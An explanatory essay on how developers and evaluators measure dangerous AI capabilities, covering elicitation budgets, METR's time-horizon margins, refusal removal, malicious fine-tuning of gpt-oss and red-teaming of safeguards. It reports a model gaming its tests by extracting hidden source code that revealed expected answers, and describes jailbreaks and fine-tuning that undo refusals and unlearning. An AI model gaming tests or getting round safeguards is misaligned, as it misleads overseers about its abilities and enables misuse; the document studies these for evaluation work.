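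AISI also tracks progress on a set of narrower cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these, which take a person up to 12 hours. That small budget would have hidden the models' ability on the simulated network, but it was plenty for the narrower tasks, which had become too easy to show how much further the models could go.

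A run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. The lone novice from the last section, who has $1,000, could buy around 100 runs at the average price. Hardly any realistic adversary has so little money that evaluators would be justified in testing with a small budget.

Some evidence suggests that the gains run out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that performance levels off at some number of tokens for models from every period it covers. Matching the benefit of a tenfold increase in training computation takes about 25 times more computation when the model runs. The paper also finds that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

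AISI's results fit this pattern if performance levels off at larger budgets as models improve. Last year's budget may then be too small for this year's model. The sensible test is to run the model at several budgets and plot the scores. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the evaluators have not found the model's limit.

Such comparisons are useful only if evaluators run them carefully. Under AISI's checklist for its own elicitation experiments, researchers choose a baseline, run a small pilot study, and keep answers from leaking into the material they use to improve the model. They report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist leaves room for judgement in prompt writing, which AISI treats partly as a craft.

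### Deciding when to stop

Nobody can try every technique, so evaluators need a rule for when they have done enough. METR's guidelines start with basic elicitation, in which evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They also give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room to reason in steps, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

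They then work through the practice tasks, or development set, and sort what goes wrong into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs:

| Type of failure | Example | In the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model does half the task and suggests that someone else finish it | Fix it or count a success |
| Real | The model forgets its goal partway through | Count a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model does a long calculation in its head when it could write code | Either of the above |

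How evaluators classify failures can change the result a good deal. Suppose a model fails 10 of 20 test tasks, four for spurious reasons, four for real ones and two because of tradeoffs. Its raw score is 50%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 70%, and counting the tradeoff failures too raises it to 80%. METR accepts that its method can overstate a model's ability if evaluators wrongly excuse a real failure, or understate it if they miss a weakness that is easy to fix but never shows up as a distinct error.

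Practice ends once the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They may also stop after tackling the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on a separate test set, because a fix can work only on the practice tasks. If the model does much better in practice than in the test, the evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the practice tasks. In that case, METR suggests trying a less closely tuned agent to see whether it does better.

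An attacker has no reason to keep to this split. Someone who wants to break into one kind of system can practise on that system for months and only needs a method that works there. A test score on unfamiliar tasks can therefore understate what an attacker would get from the model on a familiar one. When the threat model includes specialists, this is a good reason to include close copies of the harmful task in the practice set.

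The guidelines also list signs of a flawed evaluation. Elicitation may have been poor if the model fails easy tasks, or if its scores vary widely between attempts at the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If rerunning or excluding some attempts makes the total score much lower, METR regards this as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the result. It also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known.

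At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they don't think another team would be likely to beat their test score by much, and that their safety margin is large enough. They vouch only that no approach they know of would predictably work. They don't have to rule out a possibility METR points out, that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large improvement within a week.

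METR would ideally check these declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score. Its own attempt to improve on OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to such a check, and it found little improvement. An outside evaluator may also lack better methods that the developer knows and keeps private. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

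### Calculating a safety margin

A safety margin allows for the improvements that evaluators did not find. METR's proposed method for scoring autonomous AI systems makes such a margin easy to add. The method sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6 at 64 to 256 hours.

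The evaluators work out the model's average success rate at each level and add up the rates. In one of METR's examples, a model always succeeds at level 0. It succeeds 94% of the time at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4, and never above that. Its total level is

*L* = 1 + 0.94 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 3.34.

A formula then converts the level into a time horizon in hours:

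*H* = 4^*L* / 60 = 4^3.34 / 60 ≈ 1.7 hours.

This is roughly the length of task at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. Adding a margin of half a level raises *L* to 3.84 and the horizon to 4^3.84 / 60, or about 3.4 hours. Half a level always doubles the horizon, because 4^0.5 = 2. If the developer had set its threshold at three hours, the model would pass on its measured score but fail with the margin added.

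METR did not recommend a particular margin, but its GPT-4 experiment gives a sense of scale. In that experiment, METR's own work added 8 percentage points to the success rate, and OpenAI's training added 25. Adding 8 points at every level in this example, while capping success at 100%, would raise the total by 0.46, or about half a level. Adding 25 points would raise it by 1.26 and bring the horizon to nearly 10 hours. The comparison is only illustrative because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that a margin of half a level could cover some minor improvements to a well-trained agent and would be far too small if the evaluators had skipped the basic fine-tuning.

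Developers need to allow separately for chance in test results, because METR found that the same agent can perform very differently on repeated attempts at the same task. A developer that needs 95% confidence should check that the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold. If it isn't, the developer can run all the tasks again or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Evaluators can also build in a margin by lowering the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. A low pass mark makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, because a 10% chance of success per attempt gives a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

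METR also offered a deliberately cautious limit of a one-hour horizon. It thought that keeping, using or releasing a model below this limit was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Frontier models are now far past this limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

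### What METR measures now

METR now uses a different calculation, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The team still chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set. It then makes six attempts at each task in a larger test set and checks whether the model cheated or ran short of tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

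By May 2026, METR was warning that time-horizon results above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. Its new measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrate on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential, but models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

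How evaluators score cheating can now affect a result more than any plausible margin. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

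The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 2.3 levels in the 2024 formula. A half-level margin would cover less than a quarter of that. It also isn't obvious that cheating should count as failure for every threat model. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the software task, but it has shown some skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which is what a cybersecurity evaluator wants to know about. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it had to rely on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

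The human times behind the horizon are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which alone is more than a half-level margin. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of whether a particular model's horizon is below a fixed number of hours.

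### When a margin is enough

A margin can replace further elicitation when the evaluators have done the basic work, extra effort has stopped improving the score, and the model is still well short of the threshold. The model with a horizon of 1.7 hours would meet the last condition if the threshold were eight hours, more than a full level above it. Another month of work would then probably not change the decision. If the threshold were three hours, the result would depend entirely on the size of the margin. More elicitation couldn't lower the measured score, but it could justify a smaller margin by showing that others could raise the score only a little.

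The calculation also assumes that equal margins represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling is a weak margin for a model in the lower range, where a small improvement in elicitation could double its horizon, and a stronger one for a model that already handles tasks of several hours.

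Extrapolation fails altogether when success comes suddenly. In The Last Ones, for example, if a model never completes the simulation at 5, 10 or 20 million tokens, evaluators can't use those scores to predict whether it will succeed at 30 million. Giving credit for completed parts of the attack might reveal some progress. Otherwise, evaluators have to do the larger run, and its expense is small compared with the consequences of being wrong.

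Margins taken from one field are also unreliable in another. Davidson and colleagues warn that some techniques improve only a narrow ability, and cite researchers who connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it synthesize chemicals. METR designed its 2024 protocol for systems that can do harm without people, and excluded models that help people make weapons by giving advice or technical insights. So a half-level margin measured in hours of software work doesn't translate into a margin for biology. Evaluators concerned with biological weapons need to give the model the tools a biologist would use and measure the improvement directly.

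The margin can be smaller if the developer can respond to new techniques as they appear. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers extend their models and restrict access when someone is building a risky enhancement. Developers can't do this once they have published a model's weights.

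## When can evaluators remove the safeguards and skip the attack on them?

If a model could not cause the harm even with its safeguards switched off, an attacker would gain nothing important by defeating them. The developer could then test a version without safeguards, show that it falls far short of causing the harm, and skip the adversarial red-teaming. This reasoning is valid, but each of its premises can be false.

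### The argument and its premises

1. The version that evaluators test without safeguards is at least as capable of the harmful task as any released version whose safeguards an attacker has defeated.
2. The evaluators get at least as much out of that version as any attacker in the threat model would.
3. The model still fails, by a margin large enough to cover what the evaluators missed and what other people will discover while the model is in use.
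4. So no attacker in the threat model can reach the capability threshold by defeating the safeguards, and their strength makes no difference to the conclusion.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, the version without safeguards scores 35, and the evaluators allow a margin of 15. If the premises are true, nobody will get more than 50 points out of the released product. The developer would make the same decision whether a red team attacking the product got 5 points or 34. A red-team score of 45 would still be under the threshold, but it would mean that the attackers had got more from the protected product than the evaluators got from the unprotected model, so the first or second premise would be false. A few days of attacks can therefore be a useful check on the premises, even when the argument doesn't need a full campaign.

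In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI relied on the first premise when they compared several models' abilities in biology. They tested a helpful-only version of o3 and treated its score as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

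The second premise depends on how well the testers match the attackers in the threat model. The other two depend on how the developer made the unprotected version and how long the result has to stay valid.

### Is the unprotected version as capable as the product?

Filters, monitoring and account bans sit outside the model, so switching them off can't make it less capable. Refusal training changes the weights, so a developer who wants a version without it has to train the model differently. That training can leave some refusals in place, and it can also change the model's capabilities.

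Any reluctance that remains will lower the score. In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Clymer calls this reluctance "harm aversion" and expects helpful-only training to remove it if the training includes some dangerous tasks. A model that is reluctant during the test would probably have been reluctant during training, and the training would have penalised that reluctance.

Evaluators can count refusals to check how much they lower the score. If a model refuses 10% of the tasks and completes 30% of the rest, its score is 27%, and leaving out the refused tasks raises it to 30%. This correction may be unreliable, because the refused tasks may be the most harmful ones, and success on milder tasks doesn't show how the model would do on those.

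Some tests remove only part of the protection. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed American models that had their "system-level safeguards disabled". Disabling these safeguards reduces refusals, but refusal training in the weights may still have lowered some of the American models' scores.

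Removing refusals can also damage a model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of removing refusals from open models and found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions more than the other method did. OpenAI had better results with gpt-oss, its open-weight model (anyone can download the weights). Wallace and colleagues reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its performance on a test of graduate-level science. Evaluators can check any helpful-only model for damage by comparing it with the product on tests that neither refuses. If the helpful-only model does worse, its score on the dangerous task isn't a safe upper limit for the product.

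Helpful-only training can also add ability, for example if it includes practice in the dangerous subject. The test then overestimates the risk, which doesn't undermine the argument but may lead the developer to restrict a model needlessly.

The tested and released versions may also differ because evaluators have to start before the model is finished. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, which it considered similar in ability to the released version. A product may also get new tools after the test. In OpenAI's biology experiments, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so a test without a browser could have badly underestimated what a product with one could do.

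Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change, including changes to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Later improvements are the main threat to the third premise. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. If the threshold had been 50%, the original score would have stayed below it even with a 40-point margin added.

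Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They are right if the limit has to hold indefinitely. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the limit only has to hold until the next round of tests.

### Comparing prompt attacks with changes to the model

The first premise would be more convincing if changing a model directly usually revealed at least as much as the cleverest prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They compare their approach to safety engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect.

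Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose its knowledge of a subject, to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would score about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

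| Model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better result from two kinds of fine-tuning with the best result from the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models, and it needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted better, but the models it produced were poor at producing fluent text.

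Unpublished prompt attacks also matter to evaluators. Some members of the team worked with AISI and had a private attack that they kept from the others. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues used nine versions of Llama, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the two kinds of attack succeeded on the same ones.

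These results support the first premise well but don't prove it. The private attack did better than fine-tuning on about 8% of the models, so evaluators still need a margin. On the original Llama, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, the best prompt attack scored four points higher than the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning may therefore be a more reliable upper limit when a model's knowledge has been suppressed than when careful prompting simply improves its use of available knowledge.

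All the models were also variants of one small model, and the unlearning experiments used multiple-choice questions, so the same ratio may not hold for a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack over several hours. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently and that it isn't yet clear how to turn such results into decisions.

A cautious estimate can also be far too high for a particular product. Prompts raised the RR model's score to only 28%, while fine-tuning raised it to 66%. If customers can send prompts but can't fine-tune the model, 66% greatly overstates what today's attackers could get. A developer whose model passes this stricter test can skip the attack on its safeguards, but if the model fails, the developer has to find out whether the safeguards would stop attackers.

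The RR result also shows that a helpful-only model isn't always enough, because teaching a model to obey may not restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. When unlearning is one of the safeguards and attackers might be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators need to fine-tune it on the dangerous subject as well.

### When attackers can delete the safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its filters, monitoring and account bans, since people can run the model on their own computers. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, mainly refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. Many users won't have the skill or motivation to remove them, but the report's concern is the determined ones.

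Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI measured how much this matters. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its score on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is how much this figure changes when someone removes the safeguards.

Suppose a small model scores 40% on the knowledge test and a large one 80%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards on and 95% with them removed. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's effective capability from 2% to 38%, and the large one's from 4% to 76%. With safeguards on, both models look harmless and differ by only two points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between effective capability with and without safeguards widened with model size in the two families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using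 models with half a billion to 405 billion weights.

Their measure is approximate. It combines a model's knowledge, tested on harmless questions, with its willingness to answer different, harmful ones, so it doesn't show that the harmful answers would be correct. But it explains why a low score on the released version of an open model is weak evidence of safety.

Adversarial red-teaming of an open model's refusals is therefore mostly unnecessary, because the developer should already assume that someone will remove them. The developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become afterwards. Evaluators can investigate this with malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model to be as harmful as an attacker could make it.

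### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The reason must largely be limited expertise, because the computing budget alone wouldn't have prevented it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2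 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its better attempts. In one stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed nearly all refusals. They then trained it further on either biology, with a web browser, or cybersecurity, with a command line and a browser.

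On a set of long questions about making biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused. After fine-tuning removed the refusals, it did better than the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed this ability.

The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

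In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was small enough to be due to chance. Without hints, all the models, including o3, scored 0% on simulated networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools, or giving up on a promising approach too early.

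The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful attempts and several ways of sampling more answers, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

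OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also thought the release was unlikely to advance what people could do with open models in biology, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests.

### How strong is the gpt-oss result?

Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training system, so the study comes closer than most to satisfying the second premise. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were also simple. They suggest that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

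The evaluators fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This error would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is safer than making it look less dangerous.

The outside review was useful but narrow. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations after reading a draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the recommendations, while METR listed eight as implemented and another as partly addressed. The changes included more practice at finding errors in protocols and a correction to the protocol test, which had been overestimating performance.

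METR concentrated on that test because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology evaluations, so the "High" decision seemed to depend heavily on it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't reveal them or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could check how OpenAI obtained the scores but not how far the scores were below the danger level, so the third premise depends largely on OpenAI's judgement.

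METR also noted that the threat model excluded some plausible routes to harm. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. Someone with much less money could then download a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI had tested.

Tse and colleagues regard this kind of sharing as central to the risk of open weights. They describe four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done so and published the result. In the notation used earlier, *s\**(*A*) for a novice could rise close to *s\**(*A*) for the most capable group willing to share its work, so evaluators who match only the novice will have tested too little.

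The amount of computing needed to run the largest open-weight models limits this in practice. Tse and colleagues think this limit concentrates the risk from frontier models among well-resourced groups. The limit was weaker for gpt-oss, since the larger version fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

### Open models since gpt-oss

Few developers seem to have been testing their models with malicious fine-tuning before release when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign of such tests for Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models.

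Expert advice now favours these tests. Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before an open release. They also want lower capability thresholds for open models, because the developer can't rely on later controls to reduce the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of open weights, but warns that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

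The test of Kimi K3 shows how much government evaluators can learn without fine-tuning. Moonshot AI offered the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July. K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model in cybersecurity. It also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

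K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the evaluators did not need to defeat them. They ran only a selection of tests and did not report any malicious fine-tuning. Their results are strong evidence of what K3 could already do, but an attacker who trained it further might do better.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model more slowly. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, and the company then extended access to its online service. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This staged release gives evaluators more time while the developer can still change its mind.

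Developers can also try to limit the worst case by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus describes a 2025 experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after training did. The best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

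OpenAI's milder measure, which roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data used to train gpt-oss, had less effect. The model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Filtering may need to be thorough to be worthwhile. Even then, a user can give the model dangerous documents to read, as Tse and colleagues point out, so evaluators should test filtered models with relevant documents and a search tool.

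### Why developers can't reverse a public release

The developer of an open model can keep testing its own copy after release, but a bad result then comes too late to act on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open models come with "no undo button". Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts a hosted model, which the developer can update, restrict or withdraw, with a downloaded file that nobody can recall.

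A developer can publish a safer replacement, but an attacker has no reason to install it. The developer also can't see who is using the old version or what they are using it for. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to cross a red line, the wider world has to respond, for example by building better defences against the attacks the model makes possible.

An open model therefore needs a much larger safety margin. Suppose better methods add half a point a month to the score attackers can get. A hosted model that the developer retests every six months needs a margin of just over 3 points. If people are likely to use an open model for three years, it needs a margin of just over 18 points. Even then, one unexpectedly good scaffold could raise the score by more than the margin.

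Newer models may make this less important, because an attacker has little reason to spend two more years improving an old open model if a better one appears after a year. OpenAI made a similar comparison with existing models when it argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do in biology. But if developers compare each release only with existing models, ten releases could each add a small risk that looks acceptable and together take open models past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. Developers therefore need to compare a model with a fixed danger level as well as with its competitors.

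### Measuring ability without a helpful-only model

The safeguards-removed argument is easiest for developers to make about their own models, because they can train a helpful-only version. An outside evaluator who has only the public product must get past its refusals before measuring anything else, so attacking the safeguards is part of elicitation.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model would complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks if it tried. The evaluator's jailbreak works on only 40% of the tasks, regardless of their difficulty, so the score is 20%. If the threshold is 45%, the model will look safe even though its actual capability is above the threshold. The evaluator can correct for clear refusals, but not easily for a model that agrees to help and then gives vague or incomplete answers.

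Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had a helpful-only version of o3, but they had to use jailbreaks and repeated sampling when other companies' models refused questions about biological threats. If an evaluator compares a helpful-only model with a jailbroken one, some of the difference in scores may reflect how well the jailbreak worked.

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models intended for the public, but it offers helpful-only versions when an evaluation requires them. Organisations that tested GPT-5's biology and cybersecurity capabilities had versions both with and without safeguards.

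Outsiders have more freedom with open models because they can remove the refusals themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues published software that does this for models of up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight graphics processors. Resources become the main obstacle when evaluators also want to maximise a dangerous ability. OpenAI asked METR and others to review its work on gpt-oss instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to train on that scale.

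A stolen helpful-only version would give an attacker the model with its refusals already removed, so OpenAI requires strict security from testers who receive one. A developer unwilling to send the model elsewhere could let evaluators use it on the developer's computers. If it won't allow that either, outside evaluators should report how often the model refused and treat their score as a minimum. They can't use a low score to argue that the safeguards don't matter, because they never tested the model without them.

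## When must the evaluation include attacks on the safeguards?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks the dangerous capability, it has to rely on explicit protections against misuse.

Testing a model without its safeguards can't show whether the safeguards work. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled, warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Sending the protected model a list of harmful requests isn't enough either, because a filter that stops everyone who asks directly may still fail against someone who spends a week trying to get past it. The developer therefore has to let people attack the safeguards.

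### Granting the capability as a precaution

A developer can reach this point without proof that its model is dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below its lower weapons threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 protections, even if it had not established that the model needed them.

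Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released the model under ASL-3 while the tests continued, and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic wanted to practise using the protections before it had to depend on them. It also found that evaluations take longer as models get closer to a threshold, because the results are harder to interpret. If a developer assumes that the model has the capability, it can release the model without waiting to find out whether it does. But filters use extra computation and block some legitimate work, so Anthropic had to set up a vetting process for researchers who needed exemptions.

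OpenAI made a similar decision two months later when it gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating. It had warned in June 2025 about the biological weapons risk from its coming models. By December it was taking the same approach to cybersecurity, before testing the models concerned. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" the High level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

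In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. Within days of the first strong results, it had expanded its attacks on the safeguards and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A model at this level could do damage before release, so the relevant safeguards included the security of OpenAI's own research systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened and red-teamed the research systems.

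OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in early September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have worked with the model under weaker controls for about four weeks.

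Once a developer accepts that its model has a capability, more elicitation can't change its decision about that threshold. The developer still needs to test for the next threshold, because it chose its safeguards for the lower one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore required a follow-up assessment, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections before it released Opus 4. The next weapons threshold concerned help to state programmes with expert teams, so the evaluators had to match a stronger adversary. OpenAI seems to do the same. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on tests for High and for Critical in biology, while the only threshold tests it lists for cybersecurity are for Critical.

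### What the attacks have to show

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Because of the word "consistently", one leaked answer would not count as a failure. But the requirement covered every generally accessible system, so a well-defended chat product would not make up for a poorly defended API.

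Anthropic deliberately did not specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. It explained that a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company monitors its systems and how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. Red-teaming was one of seven criteria, and two others covered monitoring and rapid repair.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's experts expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers from Opus 4 over weeks or months to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities mostly intact, since a jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers useless, would not sustain such a long project. The company interpreted the policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and thought that nobody could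 yet quantify the risk with confidence.

This is a reasonable reading, but Anthropic set it out in the same report where it concluded that it had met the standard. A developer that decides what counts as enough after seeing the results can choose a standard it already meets.

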